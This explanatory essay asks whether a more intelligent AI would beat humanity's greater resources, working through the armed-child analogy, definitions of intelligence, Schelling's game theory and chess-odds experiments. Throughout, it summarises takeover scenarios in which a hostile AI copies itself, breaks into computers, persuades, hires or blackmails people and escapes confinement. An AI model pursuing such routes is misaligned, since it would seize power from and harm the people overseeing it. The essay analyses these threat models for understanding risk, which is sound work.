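# Intelligence against strength: whether the smarter side wins a conflict

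## What the argument claims and the terms it needs

A small child with a loaded gun can kill an unarmed genius. Some people argue from cases like this that humans could defeat a hostile artificial intelligence (AI) even if it were far more intelligent, because humans own the guns, factories, power stations and courts.

*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the reasoning behind opposed opinions on AI risk, reconstructs the opposing argument from the words of four speakers. The argument is that AI quickly passes the human level, and that a vastly more intelligent entity can model, predict and exploit less intelligent beings, so humans cannot control it, negotiate with it or contest it. No step concerns what either side owns. The example of the armed child shows that possessions can decide a fight, but people still dispute whether they would decide one between humanity and a machine that starts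 with great skill and few possessions.

### What "intelligence" means

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "intelligence". In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter doubted that any one definition could be objectively correct. They drew on features that recur across many definitions to define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

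If intelligence includes everything that helps a side win, such as weapons, money and friends in office, then the smarter side wins every conflict by definition. The forum post *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* openly defines intelligence this way, as whatever quantity lets one choose what happens even against active opposition. Building an AI more intelligent than all humans is then the same as giving up control, and the argument needs no further steps. But under this definition, a child who uses a gun to defeat a genius is the more intelligent of the two. The definition also makes it very hard to tell which machines qualify as more intelligent than humans, because no mathematics or programming exam measures the ability to prevail over opponents.

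The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel ran into the same trouble after offering a definition much like Legg and Hutter's in conversation. He realized he had defined intelligence as power, which would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. If intelligence instead means skill at manipulating abstract concepts, the more intelligent side does not always win, since physicists do not run the world. Either way, the answer follows from the definition, so we learn nothing about AI from it.

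Worse, a single argument can switch between the two meanings. Progress in coding and science supports the forecast that AI will surpass people at abstract work, but the conclusion that it will then get its way depends on the other meaning. Patel makes a similar point when he says that current training, which aims at economically valuable tasks such as coding, does not correlate strongly with power. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* makes a related complaint about *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on machines that surpass humans. The critic finds three conceptions of intelligence in the book: the ability to perform most or all human cognitive tasks, a single measurable scale of mental effectiveness, and skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning.

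Skill of that last kind is the useful sense here, because it leaves open who wins. From here on, intelligence means skill at choosing actions that achieve one's goals, counted separately from the means one already has. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), another paper by Legg and Hutter, lists among others a definition that comes close to this: "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals". Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, describes intelligence as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also come close in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would destroy humanity. They divide the work of intelligence into predicting what will happen and steering events towards a chosen outcome, and they ask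 readers not to think of book smarts.

The forum essay *Disentangling Competence and Intelligence* gives a reason to keep intelligence separate from an agent's means. An agent that loses its legs can achieve fewer goals, yet it seems wrong to say that it has become less intelligent. The essay uses the word "competence" for the overall ability to achieve goals, and treats sensors, limbs, processing speed and storage as contributors to it besides intelligence. Tournament bridge suggests a practical way to separate intelligence from means. Several pairs play the same cards at different tables, and the organisers compare their results, so nobody gains from a lucky deal. Likewise, one side in a conflict is the more intelligent if it would do better than the other from either starting position.

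Intelligence in this sense includes finding the words that win over a stranger, but not being obeyed because one holds an office. A commenter on the same essay objects that a weak-willed person can be highly intelligent and still pursue goals badly, and would define intelligence by accurate beliefs instead. That definition may be closer to ordinary usage, but it is less suited to conflicts, because someone who has accurate beliefs and never acts is not a side in one.

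### Resources, power and decisive advantage

Resources are what a side can use at the start of a conflict, such as weapons, people, money, machines, territory, time and legal authority. The definition excludes anything acquired later because much of the dispute is about what a clever side can acquire after the conflict starts.

Power is the ability to get what one wants against opposition. It is the product of intelligence, resources and other people's cooperation, where "product" means only that all of them contribute. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write a similar idea as a formula:

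P = F(c, a, r, d, k; η)

Here P is effective power, c is the relevant cognitive capabilities, a is autonomy, r is access to resources, d is delegated authority, k is coordination with others, and η covers the surrounding environment, institutions and controls. The formula leaves the function F unspecified, so it cannot be used to calculate how much r makes up for a given shortfall in c, which is what the two camps disagree about.

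A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, Yudkowsky and Soares use the idea of relative efficiency to show how large a gap they have in mind. Alice is instrumentally efficient relative to Bob if he cannot predict any of the ways in which she fails to steer towards her goals, though she may still make mistakes. When one of her moves looks bad to him, he doubts his own analysis. He would have less reason to defer to a slightly better player, because he would sometimes spot a real blunder. Relative efficiency describes the quality of Alice's choices and does not guarantee that she gets the result she wants. A player who always finds the best move still loses from a hopeless position, so accepting that the AI is efficient relative to humans does not settle the question of the gun.

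Bostrom's 2014 book also introduced the term decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one side to impose its will on all others. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the size of the lead needed depends on the situation, since a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* proposes a test that is easier to apply. An actor has the advantage if it has the ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while it continues to develop its own.

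Dominating the world is harder than destroying civilisation. An AI that destroyed civilisation and perished with it would never have held a decisive strategic advantage, but humanity would still have lost. Evidence that an AI could not rule the world therefore does not show that humans would survive a conflict with it.

### Three claims that sound like one

Someone who cites the armed child may be asserting any of the following:

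1. The smarter side sometimes loses.
2. For any gap in intelligence, some gap in resources overturns it.
3. The gap in resources between humanity and a hostile AI would be that large.

One example is enough to prove that the smarter side sometimes loses, and the child supplies it.

Showing that some gap in resources overturns any gap in intelligence requires a series of contests in which both gaps vary. Such a series locates the break-even point, the resource disadvantage at which the more skilled side wins half the time, and shows how that point moves as the skill gap grows. The claim looks safe at the extreme. *How powerful would a superintelligence become?*, an explanatory text on AI risk, describes a range from an AI in a box, controlling no resources, to one in control of a fully automated economy. An AI that can affect nothing outside its box wins no conflicts, whatever its abilities.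 Yudkowsky and Soares also treat material as able to offset skill. In their chess illustration, the former world champion Magnus Carlsen has to give up more pieces against a weaker opponent to make the game roughly even.

The claim is weaker than it sounds, though. Let w(g, r) be the chance that a side wins when it is ahead by g in intelligence and behind by r in resources. The claim is that for every g, some r pushes w below one half. The r needed can depend on g, so one particular r, such as everything humanity owns, may not be enough for every g. If overcoming an AI's very large lead in intelligence takes more resources than humanity has, humanity would still probably lose even if the claim is true.

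So people who take comfort from the armed child are relying on the third claim, which needs a different kind of evidence. Whether it holds depends on what a particular AI could access when the conflict began, how much more skilled it was than its opponents, and how quickly its access or its advantage in skill could change. Chess games and wars can show how far skill can make up for a lack of material, but not what a future machine will have access to.

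### The reply that intelligence produces resources

The strongest opponents of the armed-child argument attack this last point. Yudkowsky, in *The Power of Intelligence*, an essay on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), complains that people call intelligence no match for a gun "as if guns had grown on trees". People had to work out how to make guns. On this view, resources are largely the product of earlier thinking, and a side that thinks much better than its rivals can expect to produce or obtain more of them, so any initial lack of resources is temporary.

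Yudkowsky and Soares describe the steps in *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?* The AI would first grow in number. Anyone with enough computers can copy a finished AI in minutes, whereas a new adult human takes decades. They estimate that about 200,000 instances of OpenAI's GPT-5 were running at any one time in August 2025, though they put little weight on comparing instances with people. The AI would then use humans' computers, industrial machines and laboratories until it had built its own, with existing robots building better robot factories. Their precedent is humanity, which began with a handful of people naked on the savannah and built a technological civilisation.

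AISafety.info, an introductory site on the subject, likewise holds that intelligence confers a kind of power, and it counts any trait that contributes to effective decisions as intelligence. It argues that an AI could acquire what it lacks by earning money in financial markets, paying or persuading people, breaking into computers, copying itself, or developing new weapons. As a precedent, it cites Satoshi Nakamoto, the anonymous inventor of Bitcoin, who made billions without anyone needing to meet him. Holden Karnofsky reaches a similar conclusion without assuming superior intelligence. In *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, he argues that AI of merely human ability could quickly rival civilisation in total population and resources.

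Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate aims, including self-preservation, serve almost any final goal, so intelligent agents with very different goals are likely to pursue them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) reports that many writers hold the same view about power and resources. This explains why an AI might try to gather them, but not whether it would succeed.

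AISafety.info says that superior skill helps only where the space of possible strategies is large and complex. Two careful players draw at noughts and crosses however clever one of them is. The site adds that the real world is complex enough, which is true, but greater skill does not help equally with every complex problem. Beyond about ten days, weather forecasts are no better than averages from past years, because small measurement errors grow until they overwhelm the prediction. Superior intelligence would therefore help more in some parts of a conflict than in others.

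Sceptics emphasise how hard it is to turn ideas into physical results. *AI Can't Beat Stupid*, in The New Atlantis, describes intelligence as potential power that its owner must work painstakingly to realise in an unforgiving world. Persuasion's *Superintelligence Isn't Enough* argues that the material world is the limiting factor, since a machine may design a better mousetrap but somebody has to make it. Pimpale lists more specific doubts: a new weapon may require energy, physical experiments and time; it may fail on first use; the victim may retaliate; and the secret may leak to rivals.

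A common reply is that these doubts are based on experience with people, who differ little in ability. In the forum discussion *Why should we assume that vastly increased intelligence results in vastly increased power?*, one participant argues that other resources matter so much in human society because the differences in intelligence between most people are small compared with the gap between people and Gila monsters. This is a fair warning against extrapolating from small gaps, but it is no reason to think that a mind far above ours could skip the experiments.

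The savannah example also supports both sides. It shows that thinking can turn into industry from almost nothing, but this took humans many generations, and no better-equipped species recognised the danger and set out to stop them. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that an AI would begin with modern industry already in place. But that industry belongs to its opponents, who might notice and cut off access while the AI still depended on it. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that access can change after deployment, as operators widen a system's role or the system obtains further help, so the limits in force on the first day are a poor guide to later ones. The reply therefore refutes the view that the AI's initial lack of resources is permanent. It does not establish that the AI would overcome that lack before humans acted, and the armed-child argument depends on whether it would.

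For each of the conflicts ahead, then, the score alone is not enough. One also has to ask:

- What did each side hold at the start, including any authority over other people?
- Could those holdings change during the conflict, through building, buying, capture or persuasion?
- How much time did the weaker side have to change them before the stronger one could strike?
- Did the side with more resources know that it was in a conflict, and with whom?

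## The armed child and similar thought experiments

The armed child is a common illustration that nobody in particular seems to have invented. In the usual telling, a child with a loaded gun meets a genius once, at short range, and the genius has had no time to prepare. Rudyard Kipling's poem *Arithmetic on the Frontier* (1886) has a version with adults, in which a cheap musket kills a British officer whose education cost two thousand pounds.

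Each of those details removes a way the genius could have used his intelligence. A small child firing from across a field would probably miss, but at two metres aiming takes hardly any skill. The gun is already loaded, so the child does not need to know how to load it. Because there is only one encounter, the genius cannot learn from a first failure. He can duck, grab the barrel or say something, but even the best of these may not save him. As in noughts and crosses, there are too few options for better choices to matter much.

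### Changing one condition at a time

The genius would almost certainly survive if he had a week's warning. He could leave town, lock the door, remove the bullets or call the child's parents, none of which requires unusual intelligence. The child gains nothing from the same week, because a small child will not use it to buy a second gun or guess where the adult has gone. The genius needs the warning as well as the time, since a week in which he suspects nothing helps him no more than two seconds would.

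If the adult has no warning, being able to talk improves his chances, but the result still depends on the child. A four-year-old who wants something may swap the gun for a toy. But a two-year-old who is pressing things to see what happens cannot understand an offer, and a frightened child may fire because a stranger has started talking.

If the adult arrives while the child is asleep, he picks up the gun and wins. Any adult could do this, so it is weak evidence for the value of genius, although a cleverer person may be better at choosing when to come. It does show that a weapon helps only if its owner can use it when it is needed. Humanity's weapons, including the nuclear weapons that people often compare to the child's gun, would be useless against an attack that nobody had noticed.

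In one variation, another adult buys the gun, loads it and hands it to the child. The child still wins, but this is no longer a clear case of the less intelligent side winning, because the genius has lost to the combined work of a gunsmith, a buyer and a child, and the child contributed the least thought. The variation helps the case for humanity in one respect, since humans can make, repair and reload their own weapons, whereas the child is helpless once the magazine is empty. It also gives the genius another way to win, since he might have talked to the buyer beforehand.

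In the variations with the week, the talk and the sleeping child, the adult's intelligence and the child's gun stay the same, but the likely winner changes or at least becomes less certain. So the chance of winning, written earlier as w(g, r), depends not only on the gaps in intelligence and resources but also on how much time each side has, whether they can communicate, and which acts first.

### Two cats and a prisoner

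The web developer Maciej Cegłowski replaces the child with a cat in *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk on his website Idle Words that criticises Bostrom's book of the same name. The physicist Stephen Hawking, who is almost completely paralysed, wants to get his cat into a carrier. He can model the cat's behaviour and think of ways to persuade it, but he can do nothing if the cat does not want to go in. Cegłowski expects the objection that choosing a disabled man is cheating, and answers that an AI would also start without a body, on a server, and would have to talk to people to get what it wanted.

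His second version uses Albert Einstein, whom he describes as burly and muscular. Einstein would have to resort to force, which has nothing to do with intelligence, and the cat could do pretty well against him. Cegłowski concludes that even an AI with a body might struggle to make people do what it wants. His next example is a real one, the emus that survived an Australian army cull.

The armed child tests whether intelligence can protect someone from a gun. Cegłowski's cat is unarmed and wins by not cooperating, so his examples test whether intelligence gives control over a creature that thinks differently.

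Matthew Gray replied for MIRI in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). He argues that Hawking's paralysis does not matter much because, in a modern economy, an internet connection is enough for the kinds of earning, hiring and copying that AISafety.info describes. To get a cat into a carrier, an AI could hire a person on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. Einstein would not need force if he had time to train the cat with rewards (operant conditioning). Gray's main point is that people, unlike cats, are social and act on abstract ideas, so it is easier to persuade, hire or blackmail a person through text alone than to persuade a cat.

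The TaskRabbit answer works, but it requires money and a stranger willing to take the job. Hawking succeeds because other people cooperate with him, but people might refuse to help a client they knew to be a hostile AI. The conditioning answer takes time, so it fails if the vet's appointment is this afternoon. Gray is probably right that language makes humans easier to manipulate than cats, but it also lets humans warn one another about what someone is planning, which cats can't do.

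Like Yudkowsky, Gray points out that guns are products of thought, and he adds that aiming a rifle is also a cognitive task. At the child's distance of two metres, almost anyone can do it.

The physicist Max Tegmark uses children to suggest the opposite conclusion. In a passage of his book *Life 3.0* (2017) that the study guide SuperSummary quotes, a disease has killed everyone over the age of five except you, and a group of kindergartners has locked you in a cell and told you to help humanity flourish. Explaining to them what to do would be frustratingly slow. Tegmark offers this as a reason why Prometheus, the book's superintelligent AI, might try to escape its confinement.

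Here, too, the children have physical control and the adult has the better mind. But most readers expect the prisoner to get out, and they expect the genius facing the gun to die. Several assumptions account for the difference:

- Tegmark's children need something from the adult, so they have to keep talking to him. The child with the gun needs nothing.
- The prisoner has months or years, and can try again if a plan fails. The genius has seconds, and his first mistake kills him.
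- A cell restrains the adult but does not hurt him. The children would have to notice an escape and then stop it, and nothing in the story gives them a weapon.
- Every other adult is dead, so nobody competent can advise the children or take over from them.

If a child at the cell door has a loaded gun and instructions to fire if the door opens, escape becomes much more dangerous. If the armed child demands a week of lessons from the imprisoned genius, the genius's chances improve. Neither story shows which assumptions fit an AI. Tegmark's story fits the way people use AI better, because they run these systems to get work out of them and so must read what they produce. It fits the people in charge less well, because they are adults who can consult experts and build safeguards that no five-year-old would think of. The passage also concerns the prisoner's motive, but a prisoner can want to leave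 a cell and never manage it.

### When not understanding is an advantage

The child with the gun is dangerous partly because he does not understand the situation. A victim can bargain with an armed robber or threaten him because the robber knows that killing someone may mean prison, which a toddler does not know. The economist Thomas Schelling (1960) wrote in *The Strategy of Conflict* that "madmen, like small children, can often not be controlled by threats". A threat works only if the other side hears it, understands it, believes it and has enough self-control to act on it. Schelling reports hearing that patients in mental hospitals seem to cultivate carelessness about their own injuries, which makes them harder to discipline and better at coercing the staff.

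Schelling returned to the subject in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his book *Arms and Influence* (1966). British and American diplomats had tried to warn Mohammad Mossadegh, Iran's prime minister in the early 1950s, about the harm he might do his country in a dispute over oil, but they could not tell whether he understood them. Schelling compares this to threatening a new puppy with a beating if it wets the floor. The threat cannot work if the puppy cannot understand it, so the owner will probably not bother to make it.

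The game of Chicken shows why a better reasoner can lose to such an opponent. Two drivers head straight for each other, and each must either yield by swerving or hold course. Suppose that yielding alone costs 1, that mutual refusal costs each driver 10, and that holding course against someone who yields brings a gain of 1. The first driver's results are then:

| First driver's choice | Second driver yields | Second driver holds |
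|---|---|---|
| Yield | 0 | −1 |
| Hold | +1 | −10 |

Let p be the chance that the second driver holds. Yielding gives the first driver −p on average, and holding gives her (1 − p) − 10p, or 1 − 11p. Yielding is better whenever p is greater than one tenth. If the second driver is certain to hold, she chooses between losing 1 and losing 10, so she swerves. Greater intelligence would only make her surer of what the other driver was going to do, and would not change her decision, because it is already correct.

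The cleverer driver could instead commit herself first, for example by throwing her steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see it. Someone who understood what that meant would swerve, but a toddler would not, and they would crash. One of the cleverer player's best tactics therefore fails against an opponent who cannot understand threats, because such an opponent cannot understand commitments either.

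Schelling points out that people who are not stupid can get this protection by deliberately giving up an ability that makes them vulnerable. An army burns the bridge behind it to show that it cannot retreat. The secret ballot stops voters from proving how they voted, which makes it pointless to threaten them. In Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, which *The Art of Commitment* discusses, a stunted chemist walks past the London police untouched because he carries nitroglycerin and keeps his hand on the detonator. He is safe as long as the police believe he would use it. The toddler gets the same protection without trying, but Schelling doubts that a responsible government can easily put on such a show, and he thinks that actually becoming fanatical would be a great sacrifice to make for credibility.

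The advantage applies only in conflicts where both sides have something to lose from a collision. Schelling says that deterrence does not apply when the two sides' interests are completely opposed. An attacker who wants the other driver dead and can cause the crash from a safe distance does not care whether that driver would have swerved.

Someone who cannot understand a threat may also fail to notice a trick. The adult who cannot frighten a toddler into dropping the gun may get it by offering a biscuit. Hawking's cat does not respond to argument but may walk into the carrier if there is food at the back. Although warnings had little effect on Mossadegh, a coup backed by the American and British intelligence services removed him from office in August 1953.

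An essay in The New Atlantis applies a similar idea to whole populations. It argues that people are never fully predictable and sometimes act in ways that plainly harm themselves, which would hinder a machine's attempts to manipulate them just as it hinders human planners. One of its examples is the failure of American health authorities to get the public to wear masks during the Covid-19 pandemic. That example also counts against the essay's optimism, because the authorities were trying to organise people against a danger, and the same unruliness could disrupt a defence against an AI.

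### A repeated game in which memory does not help

Gray claims that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent and adaptive party. A well-known mathematical result about the prisoner's dilemma looks like an exception. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

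In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) studied what happens when the same two players repeat this game indefinitely. They proved that if X remembers only the last round, Y gains no advantage from remembering a thousand. For any long-memory strategy Y might use, there is a short-memory strategy that would give both players the same scores as the long-memory one.

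The proof is short. Call the rounds that both players remember H₀, and the older rounds that only Y remembers H₁. X's move can depend only on H₀. Y's move y may depend on both, but it can be averaged over all the older histories that might lie behind a given H₀:

P(y | H₀) = Σ P(y | H₀, H₁) · P(H₁ | H₀), summed over every possible H₁

A forgetful player who used these averaged probabilities would do as well against X as Y does. The intuition in *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (2013) is that if Y plays a pattern longer than X's memory, X never notices it, so the pattern cannot influence what she does. This gives X a milder form of the toddler's advantage.

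Memory, however, is only one part of intelligence. The theorem also does not show that Y can find the equivalent strategy without remembering anything. Press and Dyson note that he would have to play or simulate the game long enough to work out the averages. If he does not know X's strategy at the start, he may discover the best reply from a long record of her moves.

The rest of their paper describes how a player with more insight can exploit one with less. X can choose a rule that makes her average score exceed the mutual-defection score by three times as much as Y's does, whatever he does. One such rule is to cooperate with probability 11/13 if both cooperated in the last round, 1/2 if only she did, 7/26 if only Y did, and never if both defected. Y then gets his highest score by always cooperating. If he does, X cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds on average. Y scores 3 × 7/11, or about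 1.91 points a round, and X scores (3 × 7 + 5 × 4)/11, or about 3.73.

Press and Dyson call Y "evolutionary" if he adjusts his play to raise his own score without thinking about X's reasons. In all their simulations, such a player gradually came to cooperate fully and accepted the unfair split, though they did not prove that this always happens. X can also fix Y's score anywhere between 1 and 3, so she can reward him for whatever habit she wants to teach him, much as Gray planned to do with the cat.

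If Y understands that X can change her strategy, he can also defect, which hurts them both, in the hope that she will offer a fairer split. This understanding helps him only if she is still watching and willing to change her mind, so his resistance achieves nothing if she has set her rule and, as Press and Dyson put it, gone to lunch.

These results are about a match between two players. Shulman (2012), in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, stresses that winning such a match is different from doing well among many opponents. He describes a computer tournament of about twenty strategies in which an extortionate one won more matches than any other except "always defect", but came second to last on total points. Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, found that such strategies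 can survive in an evolving population if they have extra information that lets them recognise each other. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) finds that longer memory supports cooperation in populations when further rounds are likely and mistakes are rare, while simpler rules do better as mistakes become common.

The theorem about memory therefore applies only to one pair of players who have the same moves and payoffs in every round, over a run long enough for the averages to settle. Press and Dyson contrast it with bridge, where a player who remembers every card has an advantage over one who remembers only the last trick. Most conflicts are more like bridge, because a careful observer can infer from earlier events what the enemy has left. Either side can also change the available moves by buying a weapon or finding an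 ally. A fatal shot ends the series, so there is no long run over which to average the scores.

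## Chess with pieces removed: how much material offsets how much skill

Chess provides the series of contests needed to find the point at which extra material offsets lesser skill, which history rarely does. A strong player and a much weaker one can agree to play at odds, which means that the stronger player starts with pieces missing. At "queen odds", for example, the stronger player starts without a queen.

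### Measuring the two gaps

Chess players count material in points. A pawn is worth 1, a knight or a bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, so a full set without the king comes to 39. They measure skill by Elo rating. If a player's rating exceeds the opponent's by d points (d is negative for the lower-rated player), then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A player rated 400 points higher than the opponent has an expected score of 10/11, or about 0.91, and every further 400 points multiplies the ratio between the two expected scores by ten. Masters have ratings of about 2200, the grandmaster title requires 2500, and Magnus Carlsen is rated in the 2800s.

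In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* (2023), the blogger titotal tested how much extra material he needed to beat Stockfish 14, a program far stronger than any human. He put his own rating at about 1100 and the program's at 3549. With a gap of 2449 points, the Elo formula gives him an expected score of about 1 in 10^(2449/400), or 1 in 1.3 million. He thought the true figure was probably lower, roughly the chance of stumbling on a bug in the program.

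### An amateur with an extra queen

Titotal was answering Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. By titotal's account, Miles compared humanity fighting an artificial general intelligence to an amateur playing chess against a grandmaster. Miles thought it pointless to go into the details of such a fight, because "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent". Titotal removed pieces from Stockfish's side to see whether that was true:

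| Stockfish starts without | Material | What happened | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 39 v 30 | One loss in 10 games | About 90% |
| Two bishops | 39 v 33 | Loss, win, loss, win | About 50% |
| Rook | 39 v 34 | First draw after about 20 games, first win about 30 games later | About 2% |
| Knight | 39 v 36 | Lost every one of a few games | 0 |

Four games are too few to establish a 50% win rate, and the rook figure is based on a single win. But the difference between one chance in a million and nine wins in ten is obvious without statistics. The missing queen mattered, so the details of a fight can matter even against a superior opponent. Titotal concludes that some imbalance of resources will always be too great, however intelligent the side with fewer resources is. He does not claim to know how large it would have to be in a war with an AI, and says his experiment provides very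 little evidence about that.

He tried to avoid serious blunders and trade pieces at every opportunity. With an extra queen, he began with 39 points of material against 30, a lead of 30%. Once both sides had lost their bishops and knights, worth 12 points a side, he had 27 against 18, a lead of 50%. If the rooks went too, it would be 17 against 8. Each even trade leaves the nine-point difference unchanged but makes it a larger share of the remaining material. Trading also removes the pieces Stockfish needs to set traps and makes the game simpler, closer to noughts and crosses.

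Titotal also works out an "equivalent Elo" for each handicap, the rating at which a player would do equally well against Stockfish without any odds. To check his figures, turn the formula round, with s as the score:

equivalent rating = 3549 + 400 × log₁₀(s / (1 − s))

A score of 90% gives a rating of about 3930, close to his 3900, and 50% gives 3549, as he says. But 2% gives about 2870, not his 2750, which corresponds to a score of 1%. Counting his draw as half a win would raise the score to about 3% and the rating to about 2945. The rook therefore helped him more than he estimated.

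Even so, the extra rook helped far less than two extra bishops, which are nominally worth only one point more. Titotal thinks this is because a rook starts the game shut in a corner and usually becomes useful late. In the opening he was in effect playing Stockfish with equal material, and by the time his extra rook could move freely he had lost most of his lead. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, gives values for the starting position that fit this: 3 for a knight, 3.5 for a bishop, 4 for a rook and 8 for a queen, taking the pawn in front of the king's bishop as 1. On that scale two bishops are worth 7 and a rook only 4.

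### Weak players waste a lead

A lead counts for less in unskilled hands. Titotal quotes Kaufman's estimates of the gap in rating that an extra knight makes up for:

| Stronger player | Weaker player, with an extra knight | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2400 | 1800 | 600 |
| 1800 | 1400 | 400 |
| 1400 | 1100 | 300 |
| 1100 | 900 | 200 |

Kaufman estimates that an extra piece makes up for a rating gap of around a thousand points for an International Master, the title below grandmaster, but perhaps 50 for an average eight-year-old. Weak players lose pieces by accident so often that one extra piece soon stops mattering. As a child, titotal often lost to his father even when his father started without a queen.

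A knight offsets 600 points at one level and 200 at another, so the weaker side's absolute skill matters as well as the size of the gap. A LessWrong commenter on *When do brains beat brawn in chess* thinks that in real life humans are like a four-year-old who is playing a third game of chess and still forgets the rules. If so, owning the weapons and factories would help people little. The comparison seems too harsh for things people practise, such as running a power grid or an army. It is more plausible for using that grid or army against an opponent unlike any they have met.

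Kaufman's estimates also cast doubt on the experiment. Between human players of about titotal's strength, an extra knight offsets about 300 Elo points. Against Stockfish, an extra rook raised titotal from 1100 to the equivalent of about 2870, a gain of nearly 1,800. Part of the discrepancy may come from applying the Elo formula to such a wide rating gap, but the discrepancy also suggests that Stockfish plays badly when it is behind in material.

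### Why Stockfish gave up its chances

Cohen explains in *How To Use AI To Get Better At Chess* that a chess program evaluates a position by estimating its chances against an opponent of equal superhuman strength. Without a queen, those chances are close to nil whatever it plays. The program therefore rates a sly move that would fool nearly every amateur no higher than a dull one, and may rate it lower if it has a clever refutation. Soon after titotal's experiment, a reader commenting on the Alignment Forum's copy of *When do brains beat brawn in chess* shared the writer Gwern's concern that chess engines had not really trained on games with unequal material. The reader expected that a proper test would need engines with at least some extra training for the task.

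*Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, an article on the chess site Lichess, explains the other problem through rock-paper-scissors. A player who picks each option at random a third of the time can't be exploited, but wins no more often against someone who always throws rock than against anyone else. Always throwing paper would beat that person, unless they noticed and switched to scissors. Stockfish plays something like the safe strategy, but a side that starts in a losing position has little to protect and should gamble on its opponent's habits.

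Volunteers have since built programs that do this. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine whose neural network learned by playing against itself. *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on lichess* (2023) announced a bot from its developers that starts without a knight. The early versions used the ordinary network with a setting called contempt, which makes the program treat its opponent as weaker than itself. Their skill depended on having the usual pieces. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge*, networks playing without a bishop "seemed to hallucinate [it] back into existence" and neglected the pawns the bishop would have guarded.

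### Training a program to play from behind

The developers then trained networks specifically for odds games. One of them, Kolby Mcgowan, describes the method in Kaufman's forum thread. A Leela network plays a piece down against a network that imitates human players, and the two never swap colours. From these games the new network learns to associate one colour with playing at odds and the other with playing like a human, so it can look for moves that people tend to miss. Some of the human-like opponents were versions of Maia, a family of networks trained on human games. Because the developers started from a strong existing network, they needed between 100,000 and 500,000 games instead of millions.

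In February 2025 the bots also gained a new search method, described in *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025). Engines of this kind explore a tree of moves and replies. Each visit follows one line down the tree, and the engine rates a move by the average value of the positions that the visits reach. On the opponent's turns, the ordinary method sends more and more visits to whichever reply looks best for the opponent, so the longer it searches, the closer the simulated opponent comes to perfect play.

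Search-contempt changes only what happens at the opponent's turns. The engine searches a position normally until it has made a fixed number of visits, N. It then freezes the shares that the various replies have received, and from then on picks replies at random in those proportions:

chance of reply a = (visits to a among the first N) / N

The shares stay the same however good or bad a reply later turns out to be. On its own turns, the engine still looks for the best move, so it can search its own moves to any depth while allowing for an opponent who overlooks things.

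Suppose +1 is a certain win for the engine and −1 a certain loss. A trap is worth +0.6 if the human makes either of two natural replies, but −0.8 if the human finds the one refutation. If N is 5 and the refutation received one of the first five visits, it keeps a share of one fifth, and the trap's value settles near 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. An ordinary search would find the refutation, send nearly all its visits there and value the trap at about −0.8. It would then choose a solid move worth −0.5, which loses slowly.

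Joshi compared both methods at queen odds against a fixed opponent:

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Beyond a certain point, more calculation made the ordinary engine worse at this task, because it got better at finding the correct move against a perfect opponent rather than the imperfect one it faced. Joshi reports that the new search gained about 150 Elo points against humans online. Mcgowan says that the search eventually finds the replies that defeat its own tricks and stops trying them, a problem the developers hope to fix.

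### What the odds bots have achieved

Before these changes, grandmasters could expect to do well with an extra knight. Komodo Dragon, an older program, won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10 in three knight-odds matches against grandmasters, according to Marcogio9 (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*. Leela, still using its ordinary network, lost 3–7 to David Navara in March 2024. Later that year the specially trained network played an unofficial match against Aleksandr Lenderman and won 14 of 18 games, losing only two. The main results since the beginning of 2024 are:

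| When | Leela starts without | Human's thinking time | Opponent | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Knight | Rapid and blitz | David Navara | Lost 3–7 |
| 2024 | Knight | 15 min + 10 s a move | Aleksandr Lenderman | 14 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses |
| January 2025 | Knight | 60 min + 30 s a move | Joel Benjamin | Lost 3.5–4.5 |
| From February 2025 | Rook | Mostly 3 min + 2 s a move | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
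| November 2025 | Rook | 90 min + 30 s a move | 17 players rated 1900–2463 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| March 2026 | Queen, in return for a knight | 3 min + 1 s a move | Jeffery Xiong | Lost 14–20 |

"Blitz" means games in which each player has only a few minutes, "rapid" games are somewhat longer, and "classical" games last for hours.

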